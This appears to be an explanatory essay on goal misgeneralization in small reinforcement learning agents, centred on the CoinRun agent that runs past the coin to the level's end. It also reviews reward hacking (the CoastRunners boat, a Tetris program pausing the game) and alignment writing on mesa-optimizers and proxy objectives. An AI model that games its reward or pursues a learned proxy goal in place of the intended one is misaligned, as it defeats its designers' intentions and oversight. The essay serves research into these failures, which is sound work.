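# Goal misgeneralization in small reinforcement learning agents, and why it was not demonstrated before 2021

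## How an agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, rewarding it for reaching the coin. When they put the coin at random places in the level, the network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

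In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, nobody had demonstrated this in an experiment before 2021, though the main components they used already existed. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), dates from 2017, and the network design, known as IMPALA, from 2018. OpenAI published the game CoinRun in December 2018, and the version the team used came out a year later in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a set of 16 games. People worried about advanced AI had been publicly discussing this sort of failure since at least 2016. To understand why the demonstration came only in 2021, and how much sooner it could have been done, one needs to know roughly how such agents learn and why a correct reward leaves room for a wrong goal.

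### Agents, rewards and training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action. In the game CoinRun, the observation is the picture on the screen as a grid of pixels, and the actions include moving right and jumping. After each action, the environment changes to a new state and sometimes gives the agent a reward, which is a number. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) so that the agent receives a fixed positive reward for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. One play of a level, called an episode, ends when the agent collects the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 steps.

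The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers (its weights). Training looks for weights that make the expected return as large as possible, where the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

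Here s is a state, a is an action, and R is the reward on the step from one state to the next. The discount factor γ was 0.999 in both the 2019 and the 2021 experiments, so each extra step lowers the coin's value by only 0.1%. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin reached at step 50 counts for about 95% of its value, and one reached at step 500 for about 61%.

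The network starts with random weights and plays badly, but some levels are easy enough that it reaches the coin by chance, and learning starts from those successes. PPO uses two outputs of the network, an actor that gives a probability for each possible action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. After a stretch of play (256 steps in each running copy of the game, in the 2021 set-up), the algorithm compares the rewards with the critic's estimates. It then adjusts the weights to make actions more likely if they turned out better than estimated and less likely if they turned out worse, and it also corrects the critic. A built-in limit keeps any one update from changing the policy too much. The agent then plays again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats for 200 million steps in all.

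The reward only determines the size and direction of the corrections to the network's weights. The network never receives the reward or a description of the coin as input. The corrections stop after training, so an agent that misses the coin in a test learns nothing from the miss.

An agent trained on a few fixed levels can score well by memorizing sequences of moves. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. In CoinRun, the terrain and obstacles change from seed to seed, but the coin stays at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues therefore tested their agents on unseen levels of the same kind as the training levels. In an out-of-distribution test, the levels differ systematically from the training levels, as they did when the 2021 team moved the coin.

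### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect coins but rewards it for every step to the right. The agent runs past the coin and earns a high score. This is reward misspecification, where the agent does well by the reward as written but the reward does not match what the designer wanted. The solution is to write a better reward.

An agent trained with the correct reward, given only for reaching the coin, may still be unable to play if the game changes after training. It may fall into a pit or get stuck against a crate. In this kind of failure, called a capability generalization failure, the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, so there is little point in asking what goal it was pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the renamed version of the 2021 work by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gives an example from CoinRun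 in which changing the contrast of the picture corrupts the agent's view.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the agent keeps its skills, but it pursues the wrong goal. The agent jumps the pits, avoids the enemies and reaches the end wall without collecting the coin. Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure, then adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on the reward it was trained with, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on it. Alignment researchers often call a wrong reward an "outer" problem, and the pursuit of a different goal despite a correct reward an "inner" one.

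In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin and an agent that dies in a pit both earn zero, so distinguishing goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill requires watching what the agent does. CoinRun also cannot illustrate the main reason researchers give for treating the two differently. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can do only the damage that accidents do, while a competent agent with the wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states. CoinRun has no such states because it has no negative rewards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a better example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving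 at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

### Why the training data cannot settle the goal

Let R be the reward function the designer intends and R′ an alternative. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Suppose that R and R′ give the same reward at every step of every trajectory the agent encounters in training, and that episodes end at the same step under both.

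Write w₀ for the initial weights and wₖ for the weights after k updates. With the weights wₖ the agent produces a batch of play, Dₖ, and the algorithm computes the next weights from the current weights, the play and the rewards:

wₖ₊₁ = U(wₖ, Dₖ, rewards on Dₖ)

If two training runs start with the same weights and use the same random draws, one with R and the other with R′, their first batches of play are identical and earn identical rewards. The first update therefore gives both runs the same weights, w₁. The same reasoning applies to w₂ and every later update, so both runs end with exactly the same network.

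In a new situation where R and R′ reward different behaviour, this network cannot satisfy both, and the rewards it received in training did not determine which one it would satisfy.

CoinRun fits the argument closely. Let R pay an amount c when the agent touches the coin, and let R′ pay c when the agent reaches the spot at the far right where the coin stands in training. There are only three ways for an episode to finish:

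- The agent gets to the coin at some step T. It has also got to the end of the level at step T, so both rewards pay c, and the episode is over.
- The agent dies on the way, and both pay nothing.
- The agent runs out of time, and both pay nothing.

Reaching the coin ends the level, so the agent never sees the end of a level with the coin already gone. It also never sees a coin anywhere else, so none of its experience distinguishes the coin from the end of the level. R′ is not the only alternative that fits this experience. "Touch the wall behind the coin" and "keep moving right for as long as possible" correlate with the reward in training just as "reach the coin" does.

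Nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, so it may seem unfair to call the agent's choice an error. Koch and colleagues grant that expecting the agent to pursue the coin may look unreasonable, but reply that this ambiguity is exactly what makes the problem hard, since more realistic environments are also likely to contain things that accompany the reward in training and may later stop doing so. That seems right, but "wrong" here has to mean different from what the designers intended. A designer who wanted an agent that ran to the end of the level could have used the same reward and been pleased with the same network.

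An agent may learn the wrong goal even if the true reward and the rival one don't agree exactly in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the true one, so training on that level never discourages an agent from pursuing the rival goal perfectly. They then allow a small share α of levels that do distinguish the two goals. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the rival goal perfectly gets the best possible return on the non-distinguishing levels and falls short by at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. For example, if the coin stood somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred, ignoring it would lower the average return by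 at most one hundredth of the maximum. Real training only gets near the optimum, so it may stop at a policy like this.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an intended objective and a rival objective have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the rival is very bad for the intended objective. An agent that competently pursues the rival objective in every situation will then perform perfectly in training and fail in that other situation. The lemma assumes that training may produce any capable agent that does well in training.

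Both results show that training can produce a misgeneralizing agent, but neither gives the probability that it will. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of the weights can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement* reports that, among more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze, changing the random seed alone could change which goal an agent learned.

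An agent's behaviour can follow a consistent pattern even where training left it open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents that had learned to reach one particular object in a maze. In mazes with pairs of objects an agent had never faced together, its choices mostly fitted a single ranking. One score per object was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The ranking is hard to guess beforehand. Shape tended to count for more than colour in these mazes, but in a maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent that had learned to fetch a yellow gem favoured colour, going for a yellow star over a red gem.

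### Two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

One condition Koch and colleagues give for goal misgeneralization is that training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the game changes. Otherwise the agent memorizes moves, and changing the game causes a capability failure. In CoinRun, learning such skills can take thousands of levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000. Those agents used a simpler network than IMPALA, which did better on new levels. The 2021 team used the IMPALA design without its memory components and trained on 100,000 levels.

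There must also be a proxy, something that is correlated with the reward during training but not later. In CoinRun, the proxy is the end of the level.

These two requirements are in tension. Variety in the game helps the agent build skill, but varying the wrong feature makes the proxy unreliable. If the coin had been placed at random from the start, running to the end would have been a poor way to get it. The experiment needs a game, such as CoinRun, that varies in nearly everything except the one feature that would distinguish the reward from the proxy.

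Meeting both conditions is not enough to produce the failure. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have finished training on the same 100,000 levels with the same skills and score, and would then have followed the coin wherever the experimenters put it. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias, and they list some circumstances that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy. The proxy may be simpler than the true reward. It may be dense (available at many steps) where the reward is sparse. Or the reward may be hard to predict without the proxy, while the proxy is easy to predict. For CoinRun they suggest simplicity as the reason, since "go right" is a very simple rule for choosing actions. This hypothesis fits the result, but they did not use it to predict the result in advance.

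The conditions are also easy to meet, as Koch and colleagues point out, because almost any practical task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. If the conditions were sufficient, the failure would be nearly universal, but Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with even mild variety in the coin's position went for the coin. Researchers therefore have to train a given network, move the coin and watch the agent to find out whether it learned to pursue the coin or the wall. In 2021 each training run took about 30 hours on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres.

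## What reinforcement learning research tested and saw, 2015 to 2020

For several years before 2018, reinforcement learning researchers seldom tested agents on new levels. The most popular benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, and Mnih and colleagues also used Atari games in their 2015 *Nature* article on "human-level control". Researchers trained an agent on a game for a long time, then reported its final score on the same game. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) wrote that the field tended to "train on the test set".

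### Practising on the test

The habit made sense while it was still an open question whether an algorithm could learn a difficult game from the screen at all. Atari was also poorly suited to studying generalization because, as Nichol and colleagues point out, its games differ so much that practice at one may not help much with another. Researchers had little reason to improve performance on new levels while nobody was measuring it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning researchers made little use of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely and was routine elsewhere in machine learning.

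A program that practises on a fixed level can score well without learning to play. Nichol and colleagues built a deliberately crude one called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which ignores the screen. It tries moves by a simple rule, records which sequences earned the most, and replays the best ones more and more often. On levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reaching the end earns at least 9,000 points, JERK averaged 1,904, while PPO averaged 1,489 with the same amount of practice on the same levels. The researchers had delayed about a quarter of the actions by one frame to make this sort of replay harder.

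*Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) was one exception. Its agents trained on 1,000 random mazes and were then tested on 1,000 new mazes of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones. In the simplest task, an agent earned a point for visiting a blue block and lost a point for visiting a red one. This was an early test of generalization, but it had no proxy for the goal like the end wall in CoinRun. The goal locations were as random as the walls, so the blue block was not tied to any fixed spot in the maze.

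### New levels in 2018

Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a benchmark with separate levels for training and testing. They took 58 levels from three Sonic games and set 11 aside for the test. The test levels contained mostly familiar objects and textures in unfamiliar layouts. PPO agents pretrained on the training levels averaged 3,128 on the test levels, about twice the score of agents without pretraining. Human players averaged 7,438.

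This benchmark was unlikely to reveal whether an agent had learned the wrong goal. The reward was proportional to how far right the character had moved, so running right was the intended objective, not a proxy for it. The agents also kept learning during the test, for a million steps on each level, and the rewards they earned could correct a bad habit.

Other groups found the same weakness in other games that year. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single level of a game called Zelda. The agents scored close to the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than a policy that picks moves at random. Training on four levels instead of one helped only slightly.

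Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in procedurally generated mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the agents had a high capacity to memorize particular mazes, and common precautions such as random starting positions often failed to prevent this. Amy Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in tasks with continuous movements generalized better the more random seeds they trained on.

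The agent may have scored below random play in Zelda because it repeated memorized moves in the wrong place, or because it competently pursued a goal that earned no points. Justesen and colleagues took the low scores as a sign of memorization, which is probably right for an agent trained on only one level.

Some of the 2018 studies tested agents out of distribution. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) measured generalization across different modes of the same Atari games. Packer, Gao and colleagues altered the internal parameters of six classic environments, sometimes to values outside the training range. Justesen and colleagues varied the difficulty between training and test. Cobbe and colleagues describe all of this work as measuring how much of its performance an agent kept when the game changed. None of these studies appears to have separated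 the reward from something that had always accompanied it.

### CoinRun, December 2018

Cobbe and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the Sonic benchmark, designed CoinRun in the style of Sonic but made it simple enough for existing algorithms to master. The program starts each level by picking one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The network's input is a 64 by 64 pixel image centered on the character. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner indicate the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Although the levels vary, the coin is always at the far right.

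They compared nine training sets. Eight were fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was an unbounded supply in which almost every episode used a new level, about 2 million in total. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of two networks, with new training sets each time. The networks were Nature-CNN, a three-layer design named after the 2015 *Nature* article, and the deeper IMPALA network. After training, they froze the weights and measured each agent's success over 10,000 episodes, on its training levels and on new ones.

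The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agents reached the coin, for five of the nine training sets.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
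| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks played familiar levels almost perfectly but failed about a third of new ones. With more training levels, the IMPALA network outperformed the other, and with an unlimited supply it did as well on new levels as on old ones. So by the end of 2018, researchers had an agent whose skills carried over to new levels, as goal misgeneralization requires.

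The coin was at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent that sought the coin and an equally skilful agent that sought the end of the level would both have scored 98.3%. The test was a good measure of how well agents cope with new layouts, which is what Cobbe and colleagues wanted, but they could not use it to determine which of the two agents they had trained.

They then tried to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels, using a fixed set of 500 training levels. They penalized large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, covered random rectangles of the picture with random colours, and made some of the agent's actions random. All of these helped, and the random actions helped most. But the aim was better play with the coin in its usual place, and an agent could improve at this while still heading for the wall.

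*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* also includes CoinRun-Platforms, a game in which several coins are scattered at random across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The episode ends when the character has every coin, dies or runs out of time. Running to the right is a poor strategy, since the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Cobbe and colleagues gave the agents a memory component and trained them for 2 billion steps. With an unlimited number of training levels, the agents averaged about 16 points a level, and about 20 after three times as much training.

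The team trained separate agents on CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level, and CoinRun-Platforms, where coins can be anywhere, and used both games to measure overfitting. It did not report testing a CoinRun agent on CoinRun-Platforms. The result would have been hard to interpret, because CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels and its picture lacks the squares that show speed. A CoinRun agent might well have failed there because it lacked the skill to play.

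*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite, mentions that Safety Gym, a set of environments for research on safe exploration, also randomizes its layouts heavily to keep agents from overfitting to them. This is a sensible way to discourage agents from memorizing layouts, but they can still overfit to a feature that the level generator holds fixed.

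### Good scores from the wrong cue

Meanwhile, several groups found that networks with excellent training scores relied on cues their designers had not intended. Such a finding is closer to goal misgeneralization if the network still acted skilfully and pursued an identifiable goal once the cue stopped being useful.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, to examine whether agents acted for the right or the wrong reasons. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, used such maps on agents trained on the Sonic benchmark. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that plays a fixed level in much the same way each time reaches a given obstacle at about the same moment, so the timer indicates how far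 along the level it is.

To check this, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still learned to earn 5,000 points on the training levels. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Scores on the unseen levels rose by about a tenth, from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network and from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN.

The agent used the clock to decide when to act, but not where to go. On a new level, a jump timed by the clock comes at the wrong moment and the character makes less progress, which is a loss of skill. The benchmark rewarded moving right, so a skilful agent had no other destination to prefer.

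The mathematical framework in the same study leaves out the CoinRun case as well. Song and colleagues write the agent's observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state of the game, f(s) is the part of the picture that works the same way in every level, and g_θ(s) is the part that varies between levels but isn't useful, such as the background. The function h combines the two into one picture. Only g_θ differs between levels, while the rules and rewards stay the same, so a policy that ignores g_θ earns the same return in every level. Moving the coin changes the state itself, because it changes where the reward is relative to the wall, which the framework holds constant.

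Their experiments do provide evidence about inductive bias. In one, which used a simple control task, they showed the networks only the g_θ part, so the networks could succeed only by memorizing. Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels, the IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even 2. The largest network memorized the least despite having the most nominal capacity, so a network's design affects which solution it finds.

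CoinRun agents trained on few levels also found shortcuts. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) argued that training on a limited set of levels encourages an agent to work out which level it is in. The agent might recognize a level by its background, or because no other training level has two enemies before the first platform. It can then play a routine learned for that level. They proved that a policy that exploits such clues can score higher on the training levels than one that would work on any level. On a new level the routine no longer fits, and the agent plays badly rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

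A related problem appeared in imitation learning, where a network learns from recordings to predict what an expert would do, usually without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions in the recordings very well but drives badly on the road, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

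de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the Atari games this was a small symbol on the screen. With the symbol, networks learning the game Pong predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not trained on, yet scored lower when they actually played. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which some networks received the car's recent path as an extra input. Those networks made better predictions, but covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes reliance on the previous action as a widely prevalent form of this confusion and calls it the copycat problem.

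A copycat follows an identifiable wrong rule, but the rule makes it drive badly, rather than competently to the wrong destination. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose resembles the 2021 experiment more than the failure does. They trained a single network that could act on any chosen subset of the available cues. The recordings could not show which cues mattered, so in one version of the method they ran the network in the environment with different subsets and used the returns to find out. Researchers who move the coin also intervene because existing data cannot answer their question, but they want to discover the goal an agent has already learned.

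Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who worked mainly on vision, gave the most general account from these years in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the arrangement changes, because it had learned to sort by location and not by shape.

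The network had learned a usable rule, but not the one its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such networks do learn, and even generalize, but show "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". This is close to goal misgeneralization, and running to the end of a CoinRun level fits their definition of a shortcut.

A classifier, however, only gives one answer per picture. It has no skills, such as jumping pits and dodging enemies, that it could keep using while heading to the wrong place, so an observer sees only wrong labels. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss agents, but none of their examples combines a correct reward, intact skills and a wrong goal. In one, a program that was supposed to play Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost, which is reward misspecification. In another, robots perform worse outside the simulator they trained in, which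 is a capability failure.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) describes most of what is needed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. It says that a good out-of-distribution test should involve a clear shift in the data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. It also recommends images that set two cues against each other, such as a cat with an elephant's skin texture, to reveal which cue a network uses. A game level with the coin in one place and the end wall in another applies the same idea.

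### The coin and the wall

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came closest, because they studied a CoinRun agent directly. They trained a simplified IMPALA network for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game, and it failed about 1 level in 200. They then tried to work out what the network had learned to detect, mainly using attribution, which divides an output of the network into contributions from different features of the picture. They applied it mostly to the critic's output, which in this game roughly estimates the chance of completing the level.

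Many of the features matched recognizable objects, including coins, enemies, walls and circular saw obstacles. Coins generally raised the critic's estimate and enemies lowered it. The critic only predicts success, and in these levels a visible coin means that success is near, whatever the actor is heading for. Its response to coins therefore does not show that the agent was after the coin.

Hilton and colleagues found that some features affected the network's estimate in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Their best guess was that the network was dealing with things that tend to occur together, such as the coin and the long wall that both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

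Other details also suggest this. The coin-detecting feature responded strongly to the speed square when it was white, which means the character is running right at full speed. In one level, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall briefly registered as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. Hilton and colleagues treated the overlap between coins and walls as a reason to interpret attributions carefully. They did not discuss what the agent would do if coins and walls were in different places.

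They also proposed that a network forms features people can interpret when its training varies enough at the relevant level of abstraction. They compared agents trained on different numbers of game levels. With only 100 levels, the features were much harder to interpret, and the critic's estimate rose so smoothly that the agent seemed to have memorized the time remaining. They called the hypothesis highly unproven.

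The researchers did change the game in one respect, by making the saws invisible. They used this as a comparison for another test, in which they edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to saws and so check that they had identified the right feature. In each case they ran 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character. Editing the weights raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes barely changed. When the saws were invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. An equivalent experiment on the coin would have meant moving it and recording where the character went, as the 2021 team later did with the same agent.

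## What alignment researchers predicted and proposed, 2016 to 2020

While reinforcement learning researchers worked on getting agents to cope with new levels, a smaller group who worried about advanced AI asked what goals a trained system would end up with. They argued mostly in essays and forum posts, reasoning from natural selection and from hypothetical machines much smarter than people. By September 2019 they had described experiments very close to those of 2021 and guessed at the results.

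### Daemons and a speedboat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, feared that heavily optimizing one thing could produce a new optimizer, which he called an "optimization daemon". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry on a website where he published much of his work at the time, explains the idea with evolution. Natural selection optimized DNA for copying itself, and in one case this produced brains that could pursue goals of their own. Selection favoured those goals because they at first coincided with reproduction. Once people began to share ideas, their circumstances changed quickly, and the goals no longer reliably coincided with reproduction. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital entry to "probably" 2016 and notes that Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list on 31 December 2003.

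Yudkowsky had in mind an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It might optimize some part of itself so heavily that a new optimizer, which he called a daemon, emerged there and took over. Existing systems seemed too weak for this. According to Arbital, a network with three layers, no recurrence (no memory from one step to the next) and fewer than a trillion neurons would probably never produce a daemon, however hard anyone optimized it. Nature-CNN, the smaller network in the 2018 CoinRun experiments, roughly fits that description. But the claim concerns optimizers inside the network, and a network may be able to learn to run to a wall without containing an optimizer.

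Other early discussions were even further from game-playing agents. Also in 2016, Paul Christiano considered an idealized predictor that weights every possible program by its length, where some programs might contain reasoning agents with their own aims. In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether daemons would be a problem for ideal agents. Christiano later brought the idea closer to ordinary machine learning in a post on worst-case performance, which the LessWrong Wiki quotes. He linked to the Arbital entry when explaining why aligning AI systems built with roughly existing methods might be impossible.

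In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an example of reward misspecification in a small agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

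Anyone watching could see this problem during training, because the boat behaved badly in the game it was trained on. To detect a CoinRun agent that runs to the wall, researchers must first think of the wall as a possible goal.

### The gap between reward and result

In November 2017, DeepMind published a set of small grid-based environments for safety research. One of them tested agents under distributional shift, a systematic difference between training and test. The researchers tried two algorithms there and reported that both "generalise poorly". The phrase could describe an agent that loses its skills or one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

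A year later Leike, Krueger and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an agent should learn its reward function from interaction with the user and then optimize it. They recognized that the agent might still fail to optimize that reward, and called the discrepancy the reward-result gap. They defined this gap using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. The gap is the difference between the reward the agent trained on and the reward that a perfect version of this method would recover.

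A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has a reward-result gap, since its behaviour suggests a reward for reaching the end of the level. But the definition covers much more, because any behaviour fits some reward function. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap has a "behavioral objective" in this sense, a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the cap does and 0 to anything else. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a narrower concept that would pick out the systems whose objectives are worth worrying about.

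### Optimizers inside networks

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". They hoped "mesa-optimizer" would replace "optimization daemon", which they thought sounded too human.

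Hubinger and his co-authors first defined inner alignment as the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the reward the network trained on. A network that does no searching has no mesa-objective, so under this definition the problem does not arise. In February 2021, Hubinger still described their paper on the podcast AXRP as being about models that are themselves doing optimization.

The paper includes a toy example that is close to an experimental design. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, rewarding it for reaching something red would give the same results. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may reliably go to the blue doors or to the red objects, and the authors add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

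"Risks from Learned Optimization" did not propose running the experiment. The paper predicted mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and said that producing it in an existing system would probably require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose. Even then, the result would be hard to evaluate, because researchers could interpret little of what happens inside a network and had no precise general definition of an optimizer.

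One reason they expected more advanced systems to search is a simple model of how training and the trained network might share the work of choosing good actions. Suppose there are N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. P is the total optimization that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The network does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and it takes f(x) bits of training to produce a network that can do so. The rest of the training goes into tuning the network's behaviour, spread evenly over the N situations. The total optimization for each situation is then

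(P − f(x))/N + x

An extra bit of searching adds 1 to this total and subtracts 1/N for each bit of training it requires. It therefore raises the total if it requires fewer than N bits of training, so searching is more useful in more varied environments.

This argument implies that procedural generation should encourage search, but the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. That assumption fits CoinRun poorly, because a jump that clears a pit in one level will clear a similar pit in the next. A network might handle 100,000 levels with a modest set of learned responses. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

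### Proxies as causes and effects

Much of the same paper's discussion of proxies applies whether or not the network searches. Suppose a designer trains a robot to clean a room, and the robot learns to sweep dusty floors as many times as it can. Sweeping makes the room cleaner, so the robot scores well in training. The authors call this side-effect alignment, because pursuing the proxy produces the intended result as a side effect. But if the robot is later able to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will do so.

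The robot might instead learn to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do that is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans. This is instrumental alignment, and it lasts only until the robot finds an easier source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant. In instrumental alignment, pursuing the intended objective increases the proxy, whereas pursuing a side-effect proxy increases the intended objective. In mixed cases, some third thing increases both. A CoinRun agent that heads for the far wall has a side-effect proxy, because running there takes it into the coin.

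Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favour a proxy over the real objective. One is that many objectives may fit the training data and most of them are wrong, though which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias.

Another reason an agent might learn a proxy is that the proxy takes less work to pursue. In the paper's example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to figure out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than simply disliking pain. Proxies may also be simpler to represent, since among so many candidates some are probably simpler than the real objective.

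They also considered the order in which a network learns. Training improves the weights in small steps, so a part of the network that is useful by itself tends to develop before a part that depends on others. Knowing how to reach the proxy is useful immediately, but knowing how the proxy leads to the reward is useful only once the agent can reach the proxy. They therefore expected agents to learn to pursue proxies well first and perhaps become better aligned later. In CoinRun, though, longer training on the usual levels does not push the agent to switch from the proxy to the intended goal.

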